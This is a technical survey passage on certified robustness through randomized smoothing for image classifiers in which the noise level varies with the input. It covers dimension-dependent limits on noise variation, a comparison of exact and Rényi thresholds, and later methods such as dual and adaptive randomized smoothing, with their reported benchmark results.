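To get a limit without computing chi-squared probabilities, Súkeník and colleagues use two standard facts. The median of a chi-squared variable is below its mean N. And by the Chernoff bound, which limits how often a sum of independent values strays far from its mean, the variable falls below zN with probability at most (z · e^(1−z))^(N/2), for z between 0 and 1. Putting z = (σ1/σ0)² gives Theorem 2.4. If σ1 is below σ0 and

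ln(σ1²/σ0²) + 1 − σ1²/σ0² < 2 ln(1 − p_A)/N,

then x1 cannot be certified from x0. For σ1 above σ0, the condition is the same with σ1²/σ0² multiplied by (N − 1)/N.

Corollary 2.5 is a simpler and slightly weaker version for σ1 below σ0. It rules out certification whenever

σ1/σ0 < √( 1 − 2√( −ln(1 − p_A)/N ) ).

For p_A = 0.99 on CIFAR-10, this comes to 0.9605, while the theorem gives 0.9615.

Both results rule out pairs of noise levels at every distance. They don't show that the remaining pairs can be certified. Súkeník and colleagues list the ratios σ1/σ0 below which certification is impossible:

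| p_A | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

ImageNet has 64 times as many coordinates as CIFAR-10, and its allowed difference is about an eighth as large, as expected if the difference shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of coordinates.

These limits hold for any proof that uses only the votes at x0, as long as the rule for σ(x) does not depend on the network. The ball defines a classifier for which A gets the share p_A of the votes at x0 but loses at x1, so any such proof that certified x1 would be wrong for this classifier.

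Estimating the runner-up class's probability separately helps only a little. In their conference slides, Súkeník and colleagues state the theorem with p_B in place of 1 − p_A. An image with p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.001 would therefore move down one row in the table, from 0.961 to 0.953 on CIFAR-10. They add that there is no reason for p_B to fall as the dimension rises.

A higher resolution also doesn't let the noise level vary more across a dataset. Distances between images grow as √N, which by itself would let σ(x) change more between them. But to cover the same change per pixel, the certified radius also has to grow as √N. Within that radius σ may change only by a fraction of order 1/√N, so the allowed rate of change per unit of distance falls as 1/N. Multiplying this rate by the distance between two images gives 1/√N again. Súkeník and colleagues offer this argument as a sketch, and it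 assumes that distances to the decision boundary grow in proportion to distances between images.

### The exact threshold and the Rényi threshold

Súkeník and colleagues call the limits in Theorem 2.4 "very tight", and they support this with plots of the theorem's threshold against the ratio at which ξ(0) equals one half. The second ratio is the exact threshold. For CIFAR-10, with σ1 below σ0, the values compare as follows:

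| p_A | Limit from Theorem 2.4 | Exact threshold | Rényi threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| 0.999 | 0.953 | 0.961 | 0.967 |
| 0.99993 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.959 |

The theorem's ratios are all within about 0.01 of the exact ones, but someone designing a rule for σ(x) needs to know how far the ratio can be from 1, and the theorem overstates that distance. At p_A = 0.99, the theorem allows a difference of 3.9%, while the true limit is 3.0%. At p_A = 0.9, it overstates the allowed difference by about two thirds. A larger N does not reduce this relative overstatement, because both differences shrink at the same rate.

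The Rényi threshold at p_A = 0.99 allows 2.4%. It is on the safe side of the exact threshold, as it must be, and the gap has a simple size. The ball's surface is Φ⁻¹(p_A) standard deviations inside the shell, and one standard deviation is a fraction 1/√(2N) of the shell's radius. The largest allowed relative difference is therefore about

Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(2N).

The Rényi limit has the same form, with R_eq/σ0 in the numerator. The two numerators are the exact radius and the Rényi radius for equal noise, in units of σ. In any high dimension, the noise difference allowed by the Rényi proof is therefore a fifth smaller than the exact limit, just as its radius is a fifth smaller than the exact radius.

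For small differences, the Pythagorean condition also carries over to the exact method. If R_C is the exact radius for equal noise and s = ln(σ1/σ0), a point at distance L is certified when approximately

L² + 2Nσ0²s² < R_C².

With σ0 = 0.5, σ1 = 0.49 and p_A = 0.99, the exact radius on CIFAR-10 is about 0.85, compared with 0.55 from the Rényi bound. The gap is wider than with equal noise because the Rényi bound allows less divergence, so the difference in noise uses up a larger share of it. A better proof is therefore useful when the noise levels are close.

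The exact method gives no useful improvement for a difference of 20%. At this ratio of 0.8, with p_A = 0.99, it certifies some radius in up to 63 dimensions, while the Rényi method stops at 47. On CIFAR-10, Theorem 2.4 requires 1 − p_A to be below about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁸, the exact condition requires about 10⁻⁵⁹, and the Rényi condition requires 10⁻⁶⁵.

### Other routes to the same rate

A result from probability theory, unconnected with classifiers, gives the same dependence on N. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, bound the total variation distance between two Gaussians. For two Gaussians with the same centre and noise levels σ0 and σ1, it is between 1/100 and 3/2 times

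min( 1, √N · |σ1²/σ0² − 1| ).

The constants are far apart, and Devroye and colleagues did not try to optimise them, so the result gives no usable threshold for CIFAR-10. It is certain, however, that the difference in σ must be of order 1/√N for the two noise distributions to be hard to tell apart.

Proofs based on Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change per unit of distance, might look like a way out. Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson, in *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks*, derive a certificate of this kind for noise levels that vary continuously. If σ(x) is at least σ_min and changes by at most K per unit of distance, their radius is the constant-noise radius for σ_min divided by

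1 + 2K · C_N,

where C_N is a factor computed from the chi-squared distribution. Bergstrom and colleagues leave open how C_N grows with the dimension. For large N the chi-squared distribution is close to a bell curve, and C_N is then about √(N/2), so the divisor is about 1 + K√(2N). The same √(2N) appears in the exact and the Rényi limits. On CIFAR-10, with σ near 0.5 and changing by 1% per unit of distance, this divisor costs more than a quarter of the radius, while the exact method loses about 7%.

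Sun and colleagues attribute the restriction to proofs that rely on the Neyman–Pearson lemma and present their own Lipschitz argument as a way around it. But their theorem requires σ(x) to be constant within the certified ball, so it only compares points with equal noise, and the 2019 half-space argument works equally well for those.

### Theorem B.6 and the purpose of varying the noise

Súkeník and colleagues prove in an appendix (Theorem B.6) that, for a given σ0 and p_A, no choice of the noise function σ(x) can raise the certified radius at x0 above R_C, the radius for constant noise.

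The proof uses the half-space that is the worst classifier for constant noise. Any point x1 further away than R_C in the direction of the attack lies on B's side of the boundary, so Gaussian noise centred at x1 lands on that side more than half the time, whatever the value of σ1. This classifier therefore returns B at x1 under every noise level, and no proof based on p_A alone can certify the point.

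The one-dimensional example with σ0 = 1 and σ1 = 0.8, where the Rényi radius rose from 1.91 to 2.08, does not contradict this. Both values are below 2.33, the exact constant-noise radius for p_A = 0.99. Unequal noise happened to make the Rényi bound tighter in this example.

Theorem B.6 compares certificates with the same σ0 and p_A, but the point of varying the noise is to change σ0. A rule for varying the noise is useful if a better σ0 raises R_C by more than letting σ change nearby lowers it.

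On CIFAR-10 the balance depends heavily on the standard noise level. Suppose a rule gives one image 10% more noise than the standard level, p_A stays at 0.99, and σ changes by at most 1% per unit of distance. At a standard level of 0.12, the certified radius rises by about 9%, nearly the full 10%. At 0.5, it rises by only about 1%. More noise gives larger radii, and σ can change more over a larger distance. Súkeník and colleagues give this explanation for why their own rule works better at low noise levels.

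### The assumption that remains

All these limits come from an unlikely classifier that the votes at σ0 alone cannot rule out. In the CIFAR-10 example, this classifier outputs B if the noisy picture is within a distance of 26.9 from the clean one and A otherwise, so A gets 99% of the votes at σ = 0.5.

One more set of votes at x0, taken with σ = 0.48, would rule it out. The same classifier gives A only 20% of those votes. If a real network also gives A 99% at this level, the constant-noise formula of Cohen and colleagues shows that A wins at every point within 1.12 of x0 that uses σ = 0.48. That calculation does not involve N. For a rule that uses only a few fixed noise levels, one can therefore take a vote at x0 for each level that occurs nearby and keep the smallest of the resulting radii. Each level requires another full sample, and A has to win at all of them. A rule with continuously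 varying levels would need a further argument to cover the values in between.

Ettedgui and colleagues attribute the limits of constant-noise certificates to a lack of information, and that explanation also fits here. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proposes measuring both the class probabilities at x0 and their gradient or higher derivatives.

The gradient alone would not exclude the ball centred on x0, because symmetry makes the gradient there zero. Second derivatives would help more. For Gaussian noise, the sum of the second derivatives of a class probability, multiplied by σ, equals the rate at which that probability changes with σ, and the ball example depends on this sensitivity to the noise level.

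*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) already takes votes under a second noise distribution, but its smoothed classifier uses the same noise distribution for every input, so its certificate does not cover a σ that varies with the input.

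## Methods since 2021 that let noise vary and keep a valid guarantee

Súkeník and colleagues keep their certificate valid by making σ(x) change so slowly that the 1/√N limit has little effect. Other methods hold σ(x) constant throughout each certified ball, so σ0 equals σ1 and the N term vanishes. Another approach, taken from differential privacy, lets the noise depend on an earlier noisy copy of the input instead of the input itself.

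### Noise that changes slowly

A function σ(x) is semi-elastic with coefficient r if

|ln σ(x) − ln σ(x′)| ≤ r · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

At distance L from the certified input, the noise level then lies between σ0 · e^(−rL) and σ0 · e^(rL). Súkeník and colleagues prove that only these two extremes need to be checked. If class A is certain to win at distance L under the lowest level, it also wins there under every level between the lowest and σ0, and the same holds for the highest level.

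Their Theorem 3.2 follows from this. The largest share the rival class can have at distance L is ξ(L). The certified radius is the largest L up to which ξ(L) stays below one half for both σ1 = σ0 · e^(−rL) and σ1 = σ0 · e^(rL). A program finds it by trying increasing values of L. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ0 = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the constant-noise radius of 1.16 falls to about 1.08 at r = 0.01 and 0.92 at r = 0.02.

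ξ is hard to compute when σ1 is very close to σ0. The worst-case ball is then huge and its centre is far from the image, so the arguments to the chi-squared function become very large and the computation becomes unstable. For small L, the program uses a larger difference in noise than the theorem requires, about 0.27% for a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.99. This is safe because a more extreme noise level can only shrink the radius. But the adjustment must be tuned by hand for each dimension, and numerical instability still kept Súkeník and colleagues from using the method on images the size of ImageNet's.

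### The nearest-neighbour rule

A useful rule gives more noise to images far from the decision boundary. Nobody can measure that distance directly, so Súkeník and colleagues use the distance to the training images:

σ(x) = σ_b · exp( r · (d(x) − m) ).

Here d(x) is the average ℓ2 distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, σ_b is a base noise level, and m is a constant, 5 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for MNIST. They argue that an image far from all training images is probably far from the boundary too, while dense clusters tend to lie near it. By the triangle inequality, moving x changes its distance to any training image by at most the length of the move, so the average of the 20 smallest distances also changes by at most that much. The rule is therefore semi-elastic with coefficient r.

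The experiments compared the rule with constant noise at σ_b = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.50, using r = 0.01 and r = 0.02. On both datasets, the rule gave higher certified accuracy at 0.12 and 0.25 and generally lower certified accuracy at 0.50. The gain was clearest at large radii, where certified accuracy dropped to zero less abruptly.

The average noise level explains much of this pattern. At r = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the average σ(x) was 5% or 6% above σ_b. If p_A stays the same, most of the resulting gain in radius remains at σ_b = 0.12 and 0.25, but at 0.50 the reduction in radius from letting σ(x) vary cancels it. Constant noise at the rule's average level would have been a stricter baseline. Súkeník and colleagues expect it to give about the same average radius but a sharper drop at the end.

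The rule did not help with the other two problems of constant noise, which are lost accuracy and unequal treatment of classes. Over eight runs on CIFAR-10 with r = 0.01, accuracy without an attack was 85.2% with the rule and 85.1% with constant noise at a noise level of 0.12, 78.0% against 79.2% at 0.25, and 67.3% against 67.4% at 0.50. Súkeník and colleagues call none of these differences significant, but the one at 0.25 is about 2.5 standard errors, so the rule may reduce accuracy slightly there. On MNIST no difference exceeded 0.05 percentage points. The spread of accuracy between classes hardly changed on either dataset.

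They also built artificial data to suit the rule, with one class inside a narrow cone and the points densest near its tip. In two dimensions, with r = 0.2, the rule raised accuracy from 94.3% to 96.0%. In 60 dimensions they had to reduce r to 0.03, and accuracy rose from 83% to 85%. In 400 dimensions, with r = 0.005, accuracy stayed at 62.3%. They suspect that the rule fits photographs less well because straight-line distance between two images is a poor measure of how different their contents are.

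### Regions with constant noise

In 2021, Lei Wang and four co-authors proposed dividing the input space into regions, each with its own noise level. Their method keeps every certified ball inside one region, so the exact radius for constant noise applies. Súkeník and colleagues report that it beat existing methods mainly on CIFAR-10.

The drawback is that the method creates and stores its regions as test inputs arrive. The noise level at a point, and possibly the prediction, therefore depends on which inputs came earlier, and an attacker could choose their order. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a camera that recognises faces at the entrance to a high-security building. Restarting the camera would erase the regions, and an attacker could exploit differences between the new predictions and those from the previous session. Sun and colleagues add that such a system can't process inputs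 in parallel.

Alfarra and colleagues' method, which stores certified balls in memory, has the same drawback. It assigns one class to each ball, whereas Wang and co-authors' method assigns only a noise level to each region and then uses the constant-noise formula to prove that the class stays the same.

### Certifying the choice of noise level

A rule fixed in advance would not depend on earlier inputs, but the certificate then needs a proven distance from x to the nearest point where the noise level changes. Analysing the network layer by layer can give this distance, but it is slow and scales poorly. Sun and colleagues obtain the distance by smoothing the rule as well. They call this dual randomized smoothing, a name Xia and colleagues had already used for their method of splitting images in half.

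The method adds a second smoothed classifier, the variance estimator, which sorts images into noise levels such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The estimator itself always uses noise with σ = 1.0, so the 2019 formula gives a radius R_σ within which its choice cannot change. The main classifier then votes on noisy copies at the chosen level, which gives a radius R_c for the class. Inside both balls the noise level and the class stay the same, so

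certified radius = min(R_σ, R_c).

Both radii rely on random samples. If the bound behind R_c fails with probability at most α and the bound behind R_σ with probability at most β, the combined certificate fails with probability at most α + β. Sun and colleagues split the usual 0.1% allowance for failure equally between the two bounds. In their example with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 votes, this lowers the radius only from 2.290 to 2.288. They also checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

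To train the estimator, they compute each training image's certified radius at every candidate level, using only 100 noisy copies. Choosing the wrong level reduces the radius from 1.6 to 0 for an image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, but only from 0.4 to 0.3 for one with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The training target therefore gives more weight to levels with larger radii. A further term rewards giving the same answer on different noisy copies, which increases R_σ. Finally, they fine-tune the main classifier at the levels the estimator selects.

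The main classifier, which Nicholas Carlini and co-authors introduced in 2023, is pretrained. It first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 votes. It also includes results for Multiscale, a 2024 method by Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin that uses the largest noise level at which it can certify the input.

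| ℓ2 radius | Constant 0.25 | Constant 0.5 | Constant 1.0 | Dual, pretrained | Dual, fine-tuned | Multiscale, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% | 68.3% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 32.2% | 41.3% | 45.3% | 39.2% |
| 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 25.2% | 29.0% | 34.2% | 28.5% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 12.7% | 17.8% | 16.0% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 4.7% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
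| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise relative improvements over Multiscale of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75, which are about 6 percentage points each. Constant noise is a harder baseline than Multiscale. With the same pretrained classifier, a constant noise level of 0.5 certified more images than the dual method at every listed radius up to 1.25. It still did so after Sun and colleagues fine-tuned only the dual version.

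The dual method's advantage is that one classifier gives useful results at radius 0.5 and still certifies some images at 2.0. Part of this advantage comes from the small sample, because constant noise of 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.6 with 10,000 votes but could certify up to about 1.9 with 100,000.

Adding noise levels did not help either. With the pretrained classifier, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 48.4% for the two levels 0.25 and 0.5, 41.3% with 1.0 added, and 35.0% with both 0.75 and 1.0 added. A likely reason is that each new level creates more boundaries where the estimator switches between levels, and R_σ is small near a boundary.

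On ImageNet the noise levels were 0.5 and 1.0. The fine-tuned dual method certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. Multiscale certified fewer images at the first three radii but more at 2.0, with 25.2%. Constant noise of 0.5 again certified more than either method up to radius 1.5, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%, but certified nothing at 2.0. Still, the dual method doubles the noise between some images and certifies useful radii with about 150,000 coordinates. In that many dimensions, a noise difference of even 1% inside a certified ball would rule out a certificate.

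Certifying an image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for constant noise and an average of 20.2 for Multiscale. Training on CIFAR-10 took about 20 hours on one graphics processor. Training on ImageNet took about 5,900 processor-hours, nearly all spent finding the best noise level for each training image.

The proof does not use the Rényi divergence, although the smaller 2018 radius could replace both R_σ and R_c.

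### Different noise for each pixel

Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, let the noise differ between the pixels of one image. Coordinate i gets noise with its own scale σ_i and its own average offset μ_i. If every image gets the same scales and offsets, the certificate follows from a change of units. Dividing each coordinate by its σ_i makes the noise equal in all of them, and adding a fixed offset amounts to using a different base classifier. Any known radius R for standard noise then covers the perturbations δ with

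√( Σ (δ_i/σ_i)² ) ≤ R.

This region is an ellipsoid, and the largest ball inside it has radius R · min σ_i.

They test three ways to set the noise. The simplest uses less noise in the middle of the picture, where the object usually is, and more at the edges. Another learns a single map of scales and offsets for the whole dataset. The third uses a small network to produce a separate map for each image.

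Hong and colleagues also warn that noise fitted to each image can invalidate a certificate. They propose computing the scales and offsets from the clean image x and keeping them for every perturbed version x + δ. Theorem 7 correctly proves the guarantee under this condition. But a deployed system under attack receives only x + δ, so it cannot run the classifier that the theorem describes. Hong and colleagues write that their region "conceptually ensures robustness", and their prediction algorithm recomputes the noise from each image it receives. The objection to the searches of 2020 and 2021 therefore also applies to their method.

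An extreme case shows how wrong the certificate can be. Suppose an undefended network classifies the incoming image and adds an offset pattern that stands for the predicted class. The base classifier only has to recognise the pattern. The generator allows offsets of up to 1 per coordinate, so on CIFAR-10 a pattern can have length 55, while the noise along any one direction has a standard deviation of about 1. The votes would be practically unanimous, and the certified radius would be as large as the sample size allows. Yet a small perturbation that changes the undefended network's prediction would change the pattern and therefore the final answer. The trained generators need not work this way, but Hong and colleagues observed that they produce large offsets, which compensate for the strong noise.

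Hong and colleagues' headline results come from noise fitted to each image. On CIFAR-10 they report 65% certified accuracy at radius 2.25, compared with 23% for the best earlier method in their table. These figures do not certify the classifier a user would run. The versions that use the same noise for every image are valid, but the map learned for the whole dataset improved the certified radius only slightly, and the hand-drawn pattern lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both did better on the volume of the ellipsoid than on its narrowest width.

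Storing the scales and offsets for each certified image would make the guarantee valid, but their method is meant to avoid this storage. Letting a smoothed estimator choose among a few fixed noise maps, as Sun and colleagues do with noise levels, might also work.

### Adapting to a noisy copy

Lyu and colleagues avoid the problem by never letting the noise depend on the clean input. Their adaptive randomized smoothing works in several steps, and each step may depend on the noisy results of the earlier ones. In the two-step version for images, the system first adds noise of level σ1 to every pixel. A network reads this noisy copy and produces a mask w, which gives each pixel a weight between 0 and 1. The system then multiplies the original image by the mask and adds fresh noise of level

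σ2 · ‖w‖/√N,

where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the mask. The base classifier receives a weighted average of the two noisy images.

Masking allows weaker noise because the attacker has an ℓ∞ limit. Changing every pixel by ε moves the full image by ε√N in the ℓ2 norm, but the masked one by at most ε‖w‖. If the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels, the largest shift is half as long, so half the noise gives the same protection. The certified ℓ∞ radius is

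(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / ( 2√( N · (1/σ1² + 1/σ2²) ) ).

This equals the exact radius for constant noise of level σ, divided by √N, if 1/σ² = 1/σ1² + 1/σ2². Averaging two independent noisy copies with the best weights would give the same σ, so adapting the second step does not reduce the radius. With the allowance split equally, σ1 and σ2 are both 1.41σ, and a mask that keeps a quarter of the pixels lowers the noise in the second step to 0.71σ.

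The penalty N · V_α does not appear, even though two images can get very different noise in the second step. If the first step produces the same noisy copy from the original and the perturbed image, both get the same mask and therefore the same noise level. The two images differ only in how likely each noisy copy is, and the constant noise of the first step limits that difference.

The proof uses Gaussian differential privacy, the finer definition of privacy that Lyu and colleagues also used to recover the exact radius of 2019. Rényi divergence would also work, because for ℓ2 perturbations of size L, each step i contributes at most αL²/(2σ_i²) regardless of earlier results, and these bounds can be summed. But the resulting certificate would again be smaller than the exact one.

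Lyu and colleagues report accuracy gains of 1 to 15 percentage points on a benchmark they built from CIFAR-10 and up to 7.7 points on pictures of faces. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Sun and colleagues' objection that the method does not extend to the ℓ2 norm is correct for the benefit from masking, because an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole change on pixels that the mask keeps. It does not apply to the underlying theorem, which is stated for ℓ2 perturbations and holds for any number of steps.

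*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies the same theory to a diffusion model. The model starts from pure noise and gradually builds an image that resembles the input, using noisy guidance from the input at each step. A privacy filter lets the amount of guidance depend on earlier steps, as long as the total stays below a limit fixed in advance.

### Rényi certificates in 2026

None of these methods for varying noise uses the Rényi divergence in practice. Khilji and colleagues applied the 2018 bound to filtered votes in September 2026, but they used the same σ for every input and noted that a filter that changes with the input would need a separate analysis.

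For decisions made in sequence, Khilji and colleagues also use Gaussian composition, the tool behind adaptive randomized smoothing. They tested it on a simulated robot that must reach a goal without incurring safety costs. The noise level was again fixed, but an attacker could shift the centre of the noise at each step, choosing each shift after seeing what had happened before. For total shifts of up to 0.02, the certified probability of avoiding any cost stayed above one half with all three controllers they tried.
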